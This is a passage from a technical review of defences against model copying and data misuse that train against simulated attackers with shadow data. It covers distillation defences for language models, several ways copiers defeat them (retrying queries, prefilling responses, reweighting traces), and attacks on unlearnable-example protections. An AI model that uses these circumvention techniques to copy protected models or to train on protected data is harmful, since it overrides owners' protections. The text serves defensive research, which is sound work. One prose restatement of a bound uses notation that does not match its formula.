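The calculation requires the copier's weights, which the defender doesn't have, so the defender uses a proxy student instead. Mazeika and colleagues compared proxies trained on the copier's actual queries, proxies trained on the defender's training data, and untrained proxies with random weights. They measured how far the altered answers turned a real copier's updates towards the chosen direction. The proxies trained on the copier's queries did best, and the untrained ones did very poorly. The final copies followed the same pattern, with larger errors when the defender's proxy had trained on the copier's queries.

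Only the proxy's training data changed, so this is fairly direct evidence that better shadow data make a better defence. It may also explain why earlier researchers found that untrained proxies worked better than trained ones. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that those researchers trained their proxies on the wrong data, the defender's own. Changing the copier's architecture, by contrast, hardly weakened the defence.

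However, the experiments assume that the copier sends all its queries in one batch before training, so the defender can train a proxy on them before answering any. A real service has to answer each query as it arrives, so it would have to keep updating its proxy, possibly without knowing which users are copying.

When the proxy was trained on the copier's queries and the owner gave up one percentage point of accuracy, the defence raised a CIFAR-10 copy's error rate from 9% to 16.4%. The best earlier defence raised it to 12.6%. A copy that is still about 84% accurate would probably be worth having for most purposes.

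### Altered training pictures as shadow queries

Cheng and colleagues make their shadow queries from the defender's own training pictures. Their defence, MISLEADER, crops, flips, distorts and recolours the pictures, and turns some grey. Some of the results should resemble the queries a copier sends, whether the copier uses similar photographs or generates its own pictures.

Write $f$ for the original model, $d$ for the model that will replace it and $h$ for the simulated copy. The defender looks for

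$$\min_{d}\; L(f, d;\, D_{\text{task}}) - \lambda\, L(h, d;\, D_{\text{shadow}}),$$

where $L$ measures how much two models disagree on a dataset. The copier trains $h$ to make the second disagreement small.

In each round, the simulated copier takes a few training steps to match the defender's answers on altered pictures. The defender then takes one step that moves its answers on unaltered pictures closer to the true labels and to the original model's answers. The same step moves its answers on altered pictures away from the copier's current ones.

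That step treats the copier as fixed. The defender makes its answers differ from what the copier has learned so far, but doesn't calculate how the change would affect the copier's later training, which BODAME does. The objective also rewards disagreement on the altered pictures, whereas the defender wants the copy to do badly on ordinary ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether more disagreement on altered pictures makes the copy worse on ordinary ones.

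Cheng and colleagues train three such defenders with different architectures, each against a simulated copier of its own architecture, and return the average of their answers. They found that a copy of a single defender is most accurate when it shares the defender's architecture, so averaging across architectures should make copies less accurate.

MISLEADER was tested against two attacks that need no real pictures from the target's classes. In the soft-label attack, the copier sees the probability of every class and trains a generator to produce queries. In the hard-label attack, the copier sees only the top class and uses a generator that was first trained on pictures of unrelated classes. The table gives the accuracy of the copies without and with the defence.

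| Target | Copy's architecture | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 87.4% → 40.7% | 84.7% → 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 75.2% → 39.8% | 79.3% → 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121 | 73.9% → 31.7% | 68.9% → 60.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 58.7% → 15.3% | 72.6% → 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 28.4% → 7.7% | 62.7% → 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet121 | 27.3% → 4.9% | 63.6% → 45.8% |

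With the defence, the owner's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.9% to 95.5%, probably because averaging three models usually improves predictions. But each query now has to go through all three models.

MISLEADER worked much better against copiers who see soft labels (the probability of each class) than against those who see only hard labels (the top class). A wrong probability for the second or third class misleads only a copier who sees it. Other defences are also less effective against hard labels. In the same tests, gradient redirection lowered the accuracy of a ResNet18 copy of the CIFAR-10 model from 87.4% to 79.3% with soft labels, but only from 84.7% to 84.3% with hard ones. A defence based on distributionally robust training, which prepares a model for a range of query distributions, lowered the copy's accuracy to 51.7% with soft labels and 76.9% with hard ones. The soft-label and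 hard-label attacks also generate their queries differently, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

Cheng and colleagues argue that copiers now have data similar to the owner's, but the copiers in these main tests generated their own data. In a smaller experiment that fits the argument better, the copier sent real pictures from a distribution similar to the training data, and MISLEADER lowered the copy's accuracy from 85.4% to 54.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.0% to 28.8% on CIFAR-100. Simple alterations of the defender's own pictures therefore seem usable as shadow queries, at least for small photographs.

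The CIFAR results are an easier test of guesses about the copier's model, because MISLEADER had trained against all three architectures in the table. They don't show how it would do against a fourth. The paper also has a theorem about the distance between generated and real queries, but it applies to the copier's generator and doesn't address how well altered pictures stand in for real queries.

### Scoring each word with a proxy student

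Modern language models often work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, is valuable to someone copying the model because a student model can learn the method from it as well as the answer. Several companies therefore hide the traces or show customers only summaries.

In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues propose a way to show the traces but make them less useful for training. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawn at random from candidates with different probabilities. The defence raises the probability of tokens that would harm a student model trained on them, as long as those tokens are also reasonably likely under the teacher model.

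To estimate the harm, the defender needs a proxy student and a holdout set, which contains examples of the task it wants to protect. Write $\theta$ for the proxy's weights, $L(\theta)$ for its loss on the holdout set and $p_S(v)$ for the probability it gives to a candidate token $v$. A small training step on $v$ moves the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log p_S(v)$. The resulting change in the holdout loss is therefore proportional to

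$$s(v) = \big\langle \nabla_\theta L(\theta),\; \nabla_\theta \log p_S(v) \big\rangle.$$

A positive score means that training on the token would make the student worse at the task. If the teacher's own probability for the token is $p_T(v)$, the defender instead samples from

$$p(v) \;\propto\; p_T(v)\, e^{\lambda s(v)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence.

Calculating a separate gradient for each of the many thousands of possible tokens would be too slow. But $s(v)$ is also the rate at which $\log p_S(v)$ changes when the proxy's weights move in the direction that raises its holdout loss. The defender can get all the tokens' scores at once by comparing the proxy with a copy whose weights are shifted slightly in that direction.

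Suppose there are only two candidates, A and B. The proxy gives them probabilities of 0.600 and 0.400. After a shift of size 0.01 in the direction that raises the holdout loss, it gives them 0.588 and 0.412. The scores are

$$s(A) \approx \frac{\ln(0.588/0.600)}{0.01} \approx -2, \qquad s(B) \approx \frac{\ln(0.412/0.400)}{0.01} \approx 3.$$

A student would learn something useful from A and something harmful from B. If the teacher's probabilities for A and B are 0.7 and 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the new weights are $0.7e^{-0.4} \approx 0.469$ and $0.3e^{0.6} \approx 0.547$. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.46 and 0.54, so B is now more likely than A.

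The damage to the teacher's answers is smaller when the teacher is confident. If it had given A a probability of 0.99, the same scores would raise B's probability only from 1% to about 2.7%. Tokens on which the teacher is nearly certain, such as the result of an easy sum, therefore usually stay the same.

In this method, the defender calculates the scores after a query arrives, so it doesn't have to guess the copier's queries. It still has to guess the student, which the proxy stands in for, and the task, which the holdout set represents. The score also describes a single small step from the proxy's current weights, while a real student takes thousands of steps and ends up far from where it started.

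Ullah and Khojasteh's ADS-C applies the idea to classifiers. A language model returns only the token it samples, so the defence can only change how likely each token is to be sampled, whereas ADS-C directly alters the probabilities that the classifier returns. Gradient redirection also alters returned probabilities, but it does so to push the student's weights in a fixed direction, while ADS-C is designed to make the student perform worse on a holdout set.

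### Training the teacher against fixed proxies

Antidistillation sampling has to run the proxy student for every token. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this extra computation by building the defence into the teacher's weights. It retrains only the teacher's last layer, which turns the model's internal activations into token probabilities. One part of the training loss keeps the answers correct. The other pushes the teacher's predictions away from those of a proxy student, but only in the reasoning, so the final answer should stay intact.

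DOGe's proxy never changes, so the method doesn't simulate a copier's training. It assumes that text to which one untrained student assigns low probability will be hard for other students to learn from.

Li and colleagues tested this assumption on students from different model families. They defended a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher using Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy, then trained a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, which both divide text into tokens differently from the proxy, on the defended teacher's outputs. On four tests of maths, science and common sense, Llama's accuracy was 9.0 to 20.8 percentage points lower than without the defence, and Gemma's was 20.4 to 39.0 points lower. The teacher lost at most 2.4 points on any test and improved slightly at maths.

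It is unclear what these students were compared with, because the paper describes the comparison students once as distilled from the undefended teacher and once as not distilled at all. If they were not distilled, the results would be more striking, because copying the defended teacher would have made the students worse than no distillation.

The choice of training data also affected the defence. Li and colleagues trained one version on school maths problems and another on Tulu, a collection of general instructions. The maths version reduced student models' performance even on common-sense questions, but the Tulu version reduced it more on every test. An owner who doesn't know which abilities a copier wants should therefore probably use general data, although the maths data better preserved the teacher's own maths ability.

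Adding a second proxy student changed the results by less than one percentage point. But both proxies belonged to the Qwen3 family, so this is little evidence of whether more varied proxies would help.

The defended teacher's traces tend to contain more expressions of doubt and more unnecessary checking. In one case, which Li and colleagues describe as rare, the reasoning was a meaningless mixture of languages that a customer could not have checked, though it still ended in the right answer.

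### Students that choose what to learn from

In these tests of language-model defences, the student trains on every trace and weights them equally. A real copier can inspect its data before training. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built a student that does this, which needs no extra queries, only some examples of the task on which to measure its own loss.

For each trace, the adaptive student estimates how much training on it would lower that loss. This estimate, $v$, is the antidistillation sampling score with its sign reversed, calculated over the whole trace using the student's own parameters. The student then weights each trace in proportion to $e^{\eta v}$, where a larger $\eta$ makes the weighting more selective. Clear solutions get much more weight than traces that break down into one repeated word.

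Allouah and colleagues also propose a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts. It samples each token from

$$p(v) \;\propto\; p_T(v)^{1-\gamma}\, p_S(v)^{\gamma},$$

a mixture of the teacher's probabilities and the proxy student's. The proxy hasn't learned whatever the teacher knows and it doesn't, so the mixture suppresses those tokens. In the two-token example, $\gamma = 0.65$ would change the teacher's probabilities from 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.64 and 0.36. This defence needs no holdout set, so the defender doesn't have to guess the task.

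The teacher in their experiments was the same DeepSeek model as in DOGe, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

| Problems | Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
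| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 61.8% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60.1% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

With antidistillation sampling, the owner loses 5 percentage points on GSM8K and an ordinary student loses 23, but the adaptive student loses only about 5, roughly the same as the owner. Weighting the traces made no difference when the teacher had no defence, so the adaptive student's gain comes from avoiding the damaged traces rather than from a generally better training method. The results on MATH show the same pattern but vary more between runs.

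Allouah and colleagues stress that the adaptive student is still a weak attacker, because it can't choose its questions, ask again or rewrite what it receives. Its results are therefore a lower limit on what a determined copier could recover. Filtering out bad traces also helped an ordinary student, though less than weighting did.

The two defences differ in how readable they leave the reasoning. Allouah and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate whether a reader could follow and check each step. Product-of-Experts received more high ratings than antidistillation sampling and stayed closer to the undefended teacher. A person who rated 30 of the traces without knowing their source largely agreed with the model.

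Showing customers only summaries of a model's reasoning doesn't fully prevent copying either. When Allouah and colleagues trained ordinary student models on the reasoning summaries of commercial models, the students still gained some ability.

### What counts as breaking a defence

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (June 2026) argues that one must specify what the copier may do before judging whether such a defence works. It starts with a copier who sends each of 5,231 GSM8K questions once, as in the original tests of antidistillation sampling. At the defence's stronger settings, a student trained on the raw traces did worse than one that had never seen them. But the traces contained many repeated passages, and deleting these before training made the traces useful at every setting where the teacher stayed at least 70% accurate.

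Next, the copier may repeat a question if the answer was wrong. With twice as many queries as questions, retrying almost cancelled the defence at the three weakest of five settings. The paper suggests allowing a copier as many queries as an honest customer would need to get a correct answer, which would be about 1.4 per question if every answer had a 70% chance of being right. A stronger defence spoils more answers, so the copier gets more queries. With this allowance, the student recovered nearly all of its accuracy at the stronger settings.

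Finally, some services let customers write the beginning of the model's response. Starting every response with the word "First" raised the student's accuracy by about 5 more percentage points. Combined with enough repeated queries, this almost cancelled the defence at every setting tested. DeepSeek's service offers this feature, and Anthropic removed it from its Claude models starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

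These results depend partly on the subject. A copier can easily tell which school maths answers are wrong and ask again, but this would be harder with legal advice or essays, which have no answer key. The adaptive student also needs good examples of the task to measure its loss. Copying may therefore be harder to prevent in the subjects where researchers have tested it most.

A copier can also keep training after distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that these defences fail once the student practises the task and learns from its own successes. Its tests of antidistillation sampling use a student with half a billion parameters and the method's standard proxy, which has three billion.

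*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher's accuracy is not enough to measure how a defence affects customers, because a trace can end in the right answer and still be unreadable. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Ma, Yeoh and colleagues rewrite each trace after the teacher has finished it. This lowered students' scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam in many subjects, to about 10%, close to guessing. But Allouah and colleagues found that this approach could considerably reduce the quality of the traces.

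If a defence visibly damages traces, the copier can identify and discard them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore includes the chance of detection in the defender's problem, and alters only a few influential parts of each trace so that the rest stays coherent.

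## Protecting private and published data against a simulated attacker

Some defenders want to protect data rather than a model. A bank that sells a model may want to hide facts about the customers whose data it was trained on, and a photographer who posts pictures online may want to stop strangers from training on them. Beforehand, the bank can simulate an attacker studying its finished model, and the photographer can simulate one training a new model on the pictures.

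### Hiding who was in the training data

An early defence dealt with membership inference, the attack for which Shokri and colleagues built shadow models in 2016. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, trained a classifier $f$ together with a simulated attacker $h$. The attacker sees a record, its correct label and the classifier's prediction, and estimates how likely the record is to be in the training set $D$. It learns to do this by comparing $D$ with a reference set $D'$, which contains other records from the same population. The defender looks for

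$$\min_f \Big( L_D(f) + \lambda \max_h G_{f,D,D'}(h) \Big),$$

where $L_D$ is the classifier's loss on its training data and $G$ measures how well the attacker tells the two sets apart. In each round the attacker trains for several steps, and the classifier then takes one step that lowers both its own loss and the attacker's score.

On a set of shopping records, the new method reduced the attack's accuracy from 67.6% to 51.6%, where guessing gives 50%, and reduced the classifier's accuracy by 3.6%. A standard penalty on large weights gave about as much privacy, but the classifier was only 32.1% accurate, compared with 76.5% with the new method.

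The defender already has the training-set members, so only the reference set is shadow data. Nasr and colleagues argue that no attacker can do better than the one the defender has anticipated, which assumes that the defender has found the strongest possible attack model $h$. Training finds only one network, using one reference set, so it may miss a stronger one.

*MemGuard* (2019) describes a defence that alters a model's answers rather than the model itself. The defender trains a stand-in attack classifier and looks for noise that, when added to the model's output probabilities, makes this classifier misjudge membership. The service then adds the noise to its answers with a certain probability. The method guarantees a limit on how much the answers change, but it protects only against attackers who can only query the model, because someone who holds the weights can compute the original probabilities.

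### Inferring a fact about the whole dataset

In a property inference attack, the attacker wants to learn a fact about the training set as a whole, such as a bank's loan default rate. Yang and colleagues point out that news of a high default rate could start a bank run. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record, helps little here because a default rate depends on thousands of records.

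The attacker first needs an auxiliary dataset of customer records with the same columns as the bank's. It draws many samples from this dataset, with different default rates, and trains a shadow model on each to predict who will take out a long-term deposit, as the bank's model does. It then trains an attack model to predict a sample's default rate from the weights of the shadow model trained on that sample. Finally, it feeds the weights of the bank's model into the attack model. If the attacker has only query access, it uses the models' answers to a fixed set of 1,000 customer records instead of their weights.

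Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons Learned*, tried a simple defence they call property unlearning. They trained an attack model and changed the target model's weights until the attack failed. This worked well against that attack model, with little loss of accuracy, but it didn't protect against other attack models used to infer the same property. When they examined several of these, they found that each relied on different parts of the target model, so defeating one can leave information that another can use.

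### An attacker that responds

In D-S²HARE, the defence that Yang and colleagues propose, the simulated attacker has $N$ shadow models. Each time the bank's model changes, the attacker retrains with more attention to those that resemble the new version. If $F_i$ is the list of weights of shadow model $i$ and $F_\theta$ is the bank's, then shadow model $i$ counts in the attack model's training loss with the weight

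$$r_i = \frac{N K_i}{\sum_j K_j}, \qquad K_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert F_i - F_\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose three shadow models are at squared distances of 0, 1.5 and 3 from the bank's model, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.75, as in the main experiments. The values of $K$ are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, so the closest shadow model gets 67% of the total weight and the others get 24% and 9%.

Reweighting is a standard statistical correction for training on one distribution and testing on another. It works only if the shadow models cover the region where the bank's model lies. If the defence moves the bank's model far from all of them, reweighting can't make up for the missing examples.

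The bank then updates its model against the retrained attacker, using the same kind of trade-off between protection and usefulness as the objective in the first section. The updates alternate between the attacker and the bank's model until the model's weights barely change.

Yang and colleagues prove that this process converges, but their proof assumes that the attack model's loss has a single lowest point, which isn't true of the neural network they use. Convergence also means only that the defence and the simulated attacker stabilise, and a different attack might still succeed.

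### Estimating shadow models instead of training them

Training hundreds of shadow models takes most of the time in defences of this kind. Yang and colleagues train only 100, which they call reference shadow models, and estimate the weights of 400 more.

They make four altered copies of each reference model's dataset, changing up to 1,000 values in each. Some changes shuffle the values in the default column, which preserves the default rate but breaks its links with age, job and so on. Others replace values, which changes the rate itself. If $z$ are the original versions of the altered records, $z'$ the new versions and $n$ the size of the dataset, retraining would change the reference model's weights by approximately

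$$\Delta \approx -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\Big(\sum_{z'} \nabla \ell(z') - \sum_{z} \nabla \ell(z)\Big).$$

This calculation is nearly the same as the one in certified unlearning, with $H$ again the Hessian. It has the same weakness, because it assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which the small neural network in the main experiments doesn't have.

The attacker in these experiments had to say whether the default rate was above or below 5%. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for an attacker with the weights and the second is for one with query access.

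| Version of the defence | Attack success | Model's accuracy | Seconds to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55%, 52% | 89.7%, 89.6% | 142, 259 |
| Simulated attacker doesn't respond | 60%, 61% | 90.0%, 89.0% | 136, 232 |
| All shadow models trained in full | 50%, 50% | 89.0%, 89.3% | 544, 650 |

The approximation cuts running time by 60% to 74% but weakens protection slightly. An earlier defence, whose simulated attacker doesn't respond, took 566 seconds against an attacker with the weights. Adding the responsive attacker without the approximation raised this to 2,642 seconds.

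The benefit of simulating a responsive attacker is less certain. If each success rate comes from 100 target models, one per random split of the data, its standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance.

The quality of the shadow models had a larger effect. When Yang and colleagues allowed 100 altered values, the attack against a bank that had published its weights succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 50% for 500 values and 66% for 1,500. They explain that too few changes produce shadow models almost identical to the reference models, while too many make the estimated weights inaccurate. In both cases the bank trains its defence against a weak simulated attacker, which makes the defence weak too.

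The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. About 88% of the customers in this public dataset turned down the deposit, so a model that always predicted "no" would be about 88% accurate. A buyer would care more about how well the model finds the 12% who accepted.

### Customers of another bank

Yang and colleagues repeated their tests with a different secret (the share of customers with housing loans), a three-way guess about the default rate, a simpler model and older attacks. Their defence did best each time. But they didn't test data from another bank, and random samples of one bank's records have almost the same default rate. So unless they adjusted the samples, an attacker could have estimated that rate from its own data without looking at the model.

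The results of Stock and colleagues suggest that a weaker attack can still get through if it relies on parts of the model that the bank hasn't changed. An attack model trained on another bank's customers might do that. Simulating the attack with the bank's own customers may therefore be less cautious than it seems, even though it gives the simulated attacker better data than most outsiders have.

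The simulated attacker can also respond only by reweighting the same 500 shadow models, all of which represent ordinary training. A real attacker who knew about the defence could apply it to their own shadow models, which would then look more like the bank's model. The experiments don't include such an attacker.

### Altering pictures before publication

A defender who publishes data knows much of what the attacker will train on, because the defender supplies it, but doesn't know which model the attacker will train or how. The simulated attacker therefore differs from the real one mainly in its model and training procedure, though the real attacker may also add data from elsewhere.

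The usual approach is to publish "unlearnable examples", which look normal to people but spoil the training of a model. For pictures, the defender adds faint noise $\delta$ to each picture $x$ with label $y$, choosing the noise to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a surrogate model, a stand-in for the one the attacker will train. The defender makes the training loss as low as possible so that the noise works as a hidden label. A model can then get every training picture right by recognising the noise, while learning little about what the pictures show. It does badly on clean pictures because they lack the noise.

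Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, show that ordinary data augmentation can undo much of this protection. They used EMIN, a method from 2021, to protect the CIFAR-10 photographs. A large network trained on the protected pictures was 21.4% accurate, compared with 95.5% for one trained on the originals. When they augmented the protected pictures with DeepAA, which automatically chooses alterations such as crops, rotations and colour changes, accuracy rose to 66.1%. Developers use augmentation routinely, so an attacker could weaken EMIN's protection without knowing it was there.

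ARMOR includes augmentation in the simulated attack. The defender alters each protected picture before calculating the loss, so the noise has to remain effective after the alteration. Since the defender doesn't know which alterations the attacker will use, it chooses a surrogate augmentation for each class of picture from 17 alterations and the option of no change. To compare them, it takes two batches of pictures from the class, alters one, and calculates how each batch would change the weights of a helper model. It picks the option for which the two changes are most similar in direction. The idea is that good augmentation adds variety without changing what a model learns.

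The surrogate model is a ResNet-18, a common image network, to which Gong and colleagues added a component that combines information from distant parts of a picture. They added it because augmentation encourages models to use more than small local details. The defender cycles through choosing alterations, training the surrogate and updating the noise.

The table gives the accuracy of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with DeepAA. REM is another earlier method, designed to withstand adversarial training.

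| Attacker's network | Unprotected | EMIN | REM | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.9% | 62.7% | 47.6% | 29.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.5% | 56.1% | 43.3% | 28.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 28.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.3% | 57.3% | 44.4% | 31.3% |
| WRN-34-10 | 96.5% | 66.1% | 50.4% | 30.7% |

The defender used a ResNet-18 in every case, so guessing the wrong network made little difference here. It mattered more on Mini-ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. There, an attacker's ResNet-18 trained with augmentation reached 11.7% accuracy when the surrogate was also a ResNet-18, and 18.8% to 26.1% when the surrogate was a different network.

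DeepAA is a fairly easy test of unfamiliar augmentation, because it drew from the same list of alterations as the defender. Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures, isn't on that list, and accuracy with it was only 21.2%. The protection also remained reasonably effective when the attacker used adversarial training, though accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 12.9% to 34.4% when the attacker doubled the size of the adversarial changes. REM did slightly better in both of those tests.

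The results for photographs of faces are less convincing. Gong and colleagues state that every method could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Yet their main result for a ResNet-18 trained on faces with augmentation, an accuracy of 23.1%, is the figure they report elsewhere for a limit of 16. With a limit of 8, accuracy was 70.7%, which is worse protection than EMIN (42.6%) or REM (36.9%). Faces are probably what most people would want to protect, and the method needs twice as much noise to work on them.

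### Recovery with a few clean pictures

An attacker may also have some clean data. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures with EMIN's noise added, then fine-tuned it on 5% to 10% of the clean training pictures. Accuracy rose from about 10% to nearly 80%, although they allowed the weights to change only slightly. Some of this accuracy must come from the clean pictures, but a company that scrapes the web could easily collect that many clean pictures.

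Wang and colleagues therefore certify an upper limit on the accuracy of classifiers whose weights are close to those of the defender's surrogate. The limit holds with high probability, however the attacker trained the classifier. But the defender can't ensure that a real attacker's weights will be close to the surrogate's, and calculating a limit for all possible weights is infeasible.

### Rewriting text with a simulated trainer

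Faint noise doesn't work for text, because readers notice changed letters and stray words. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to rewrite the text. The method is for people who want to release questions and answers, such as course materials, for human readers only. It rewrites the questions and leaves the answers alone. In one maths problem, it added the phrase "After locating the other endpoint", which hints at a step in the solution.

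The rewriting model produces four versions of each small batch of questions. For each version, the defender fine-tunes a fresh copy of a surrogate, Qwen3-8B, for one step and measures the copy's loss on a few clean questions, usually eight. The reward is higher when this loss is higher, with penalties for text that is unnatural or strays too far from the original meaning. Training then makes the rewriting model more likely to produce versions with higher rewards.

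The clean questions come from a small validation set, with 299 to 1,017 questions for five of the six datasets and 32 for the other. This set represents the task the attacker cares about, so it serves as $D_{\text{score}}$ from the first section. ARMOR has no such set and aims only for a low training loss. Zhao and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for language models, which already know a lot before fine-tuning. However, their validation questions come from the same datasets as the final test questions, so the results don't measure how much protection remains if the attacker wants the text for another purpose.

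The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, which is also the surrogate model, before and after fine-tuning. The last column gives how many percentage points four other models lost on average when trained on the protected text instead of the original.

| Questions | No fine-tuning | Original text | Protected text | Average loss, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% | 25.1 |
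| Medical exams | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% | 13.2 |
| Many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% | 19.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% | 11.7 |
| Competition maths | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% | 5.0 |
| Programming | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% | 24.2 |

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the protected text made it much worse at science and medicine. But on competition maths, the attacker still got more than three quarters of the benefit of fine-tuning on the original text, and on reading comprehension more than half.

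The protection carries over to other models, but inconsistently. On science and medicine, the other models lost about half as much as Qwen3-8B, while on the other four datasets they lost more. Some of these measurements look unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 21.6% on the science questions before fine-tuning, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test probably often failed to recognise its answers. Adding five random tokens to the end of each MMLU-Pro question lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 55.6% to 12.3%, a larger drop than TextCloak caused. Part of the loss in other models may therefore come from how they format their answers. The programming test also had only 32 problems.

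The simulated attacker fine-tunes the surrogate with LoRA. The protection also worked against several other fine-tuning methods, but it was weakest when the attacker trained all of the model's weights, which was also a problem for Booster. Like Booster, TextCloak simulates only one step, but it did much better against long training runs. This may be because the altered text is present at every step of the attacker's training, whereas an immunised model's weights start to change as soon as the attacker begins.

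In a separate comparison, removing the reward for harming the surrogate raised accuracy from 42.7% to 74.4% on science, but only from 34.5% to 35.3% on maths. The simulated attacker therefore accounts for most of the protection on science and almost none on maths.

Diluting the protected text didn't help the attacker much. When protected science questions made up 200 of 1,000 training examples and the rest were clean questions from a similar dataset, accuracy was 40.8%, compared to 91.2% with no protected questions. Even when the other 800 were clean questions from the same dataset, accuracy was only 49.2%. Paraphrasing didn't remove the protection either. Adversarial training helped the attacker most.

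An attacker might do better by giving harmful examples little weight, like the adaptive student that Allouah and colleagues built for model copying. Zhao and colleagues didn't test such an attacker, although their results suggest that it would benefit considerably from finding 200 bad examples among 800 good ones.

### One attempt or many

A bank that sells only query access can replace its model when someone publishes a better attack. Yang and colleagues' defence runs in under five minutes on their small model, so the bank could replace its model often. It can't take back answers an attacker has already saved, or any weights it sold earlier, but it can protect itself against attacks by later customers.

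A defender has only one chance to protect published data. Gong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both assume the defender can't change anything after release. The attacker can keep the files for years and try each new model or training method on them.

This has already happened with EMIN. Someone who used it to protect their photographs in 2021 couldn't have prepared for DeepAA, which came out in 2022. They can use ARMOR for new photographs, but anyone who saved the old ones can now learn much more from them. Posting better-protected versions of the old photographs wouldn't remove other people's copies.

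A wrong guess about the attacker therefore harms a publisher more than it harms the bank, so it makes sense for the publisher to simulate attackers with more models and training methods before releasing anything. This would take longer, but the current methods are fairly quick. ARMOR took between 2.4 and 11.6 hours per dataset, and training TextCloak took between 1.4 and 19.6 hours on one graphics processor. TextCloak's algorithm allows a different surrogate model for each batch, but Zhao and colleagues used only Qwen3-8B in their experiments.

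## How distance between shadow data and attacker data weakens a guarantee

The experiments described so far tested defences against attackers that researchers chose. A defender also wants to know how much worse a defence could do against an attacker with different data. Bounds from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one source of data and used on another, partly answer this. They combine the defence's failure rate on the shadow data with a measure of the distance between the shadow data and the attacker's data.

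Theorems about particular defences rarely account for the distance between shadow data and attacker data. The proposition on attack length in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* assumes that both attackers have the same data. The noise bound of Basaran and colleagues includes a distance, but it is the distance between the surrogate data and the original training data.

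### One input at a time

The simplest case is a defence that judges each input separately, such as a classifier that looks for attacks in prompts. Give every input $x$ a failure score $\phi(x)$ between 0, if the defence works, and 1, if it fails. Let $s(x)$ be the probability of $x$ under the shadow distribution $S$, and $r(x)$ its probability under the attacker's distribution $R$. The difference in expected failure is

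$$\mathbb{E}_R[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_S[\phi]=\sum_x \phi(x)\,\big(r(x)-s(x)\big)\;\le\sum_{x:\,r(x)>s(x)}\big(r(x)-s(x)\big)=\mathrm{TV}(S,R).$$

Expected failure on the attacker's data minus expected failure on the shadow data equals the sum of f(x)(q(x) − p(x)) over all inputs x, where f(x) is the failure score, between 0 and 1, and q(x) and p(x) are the probabilities of x in the attacker's data and the shadow data. Inputs that are less common in the attacker's data can only lower this sum, and every other input adds at most q(x) − p(x), because its score is at most 1. Those differences add up to the total variation distance between the two distributions. Expected failure on the attacker's data is therefore at most expected failure on the shadow data plus this distance.

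In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues prove a similar bound with an extra term for cases where the correct answer to the same input differs between the two sources. They measure the distance on a scale from 0 to 2, which makes their bound looser. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) gives the tighter form.

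Suppose the classifier misses 5% of shadow prompts and the distance is 0.2. The bound then allows the attacker a success rate of up to 25%. Out of 1,000 shadow prompts, 50 get through. To reach 25%, the attacker has to replace 200 prompts that the classifier catches with 200 new ones that it misses. If the attacker chooses which 200 to replace at random, and the classifier still misses all the new ones, about 240 get through. If the new prompts are no harder to recognise than the old ones, about 50 still get through.

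### Attackers who train on a whole dataset

The success of a fine-tuning attack depends on all of the attacker's training examples together, so the failure score must apply to a whole dataset. It could be the attack success rate after the attacker trains on that dataset. The same bound holds, but it now uses the distance between distributions of whole datasets, which can be much larger than the distance $d$ for single examples.

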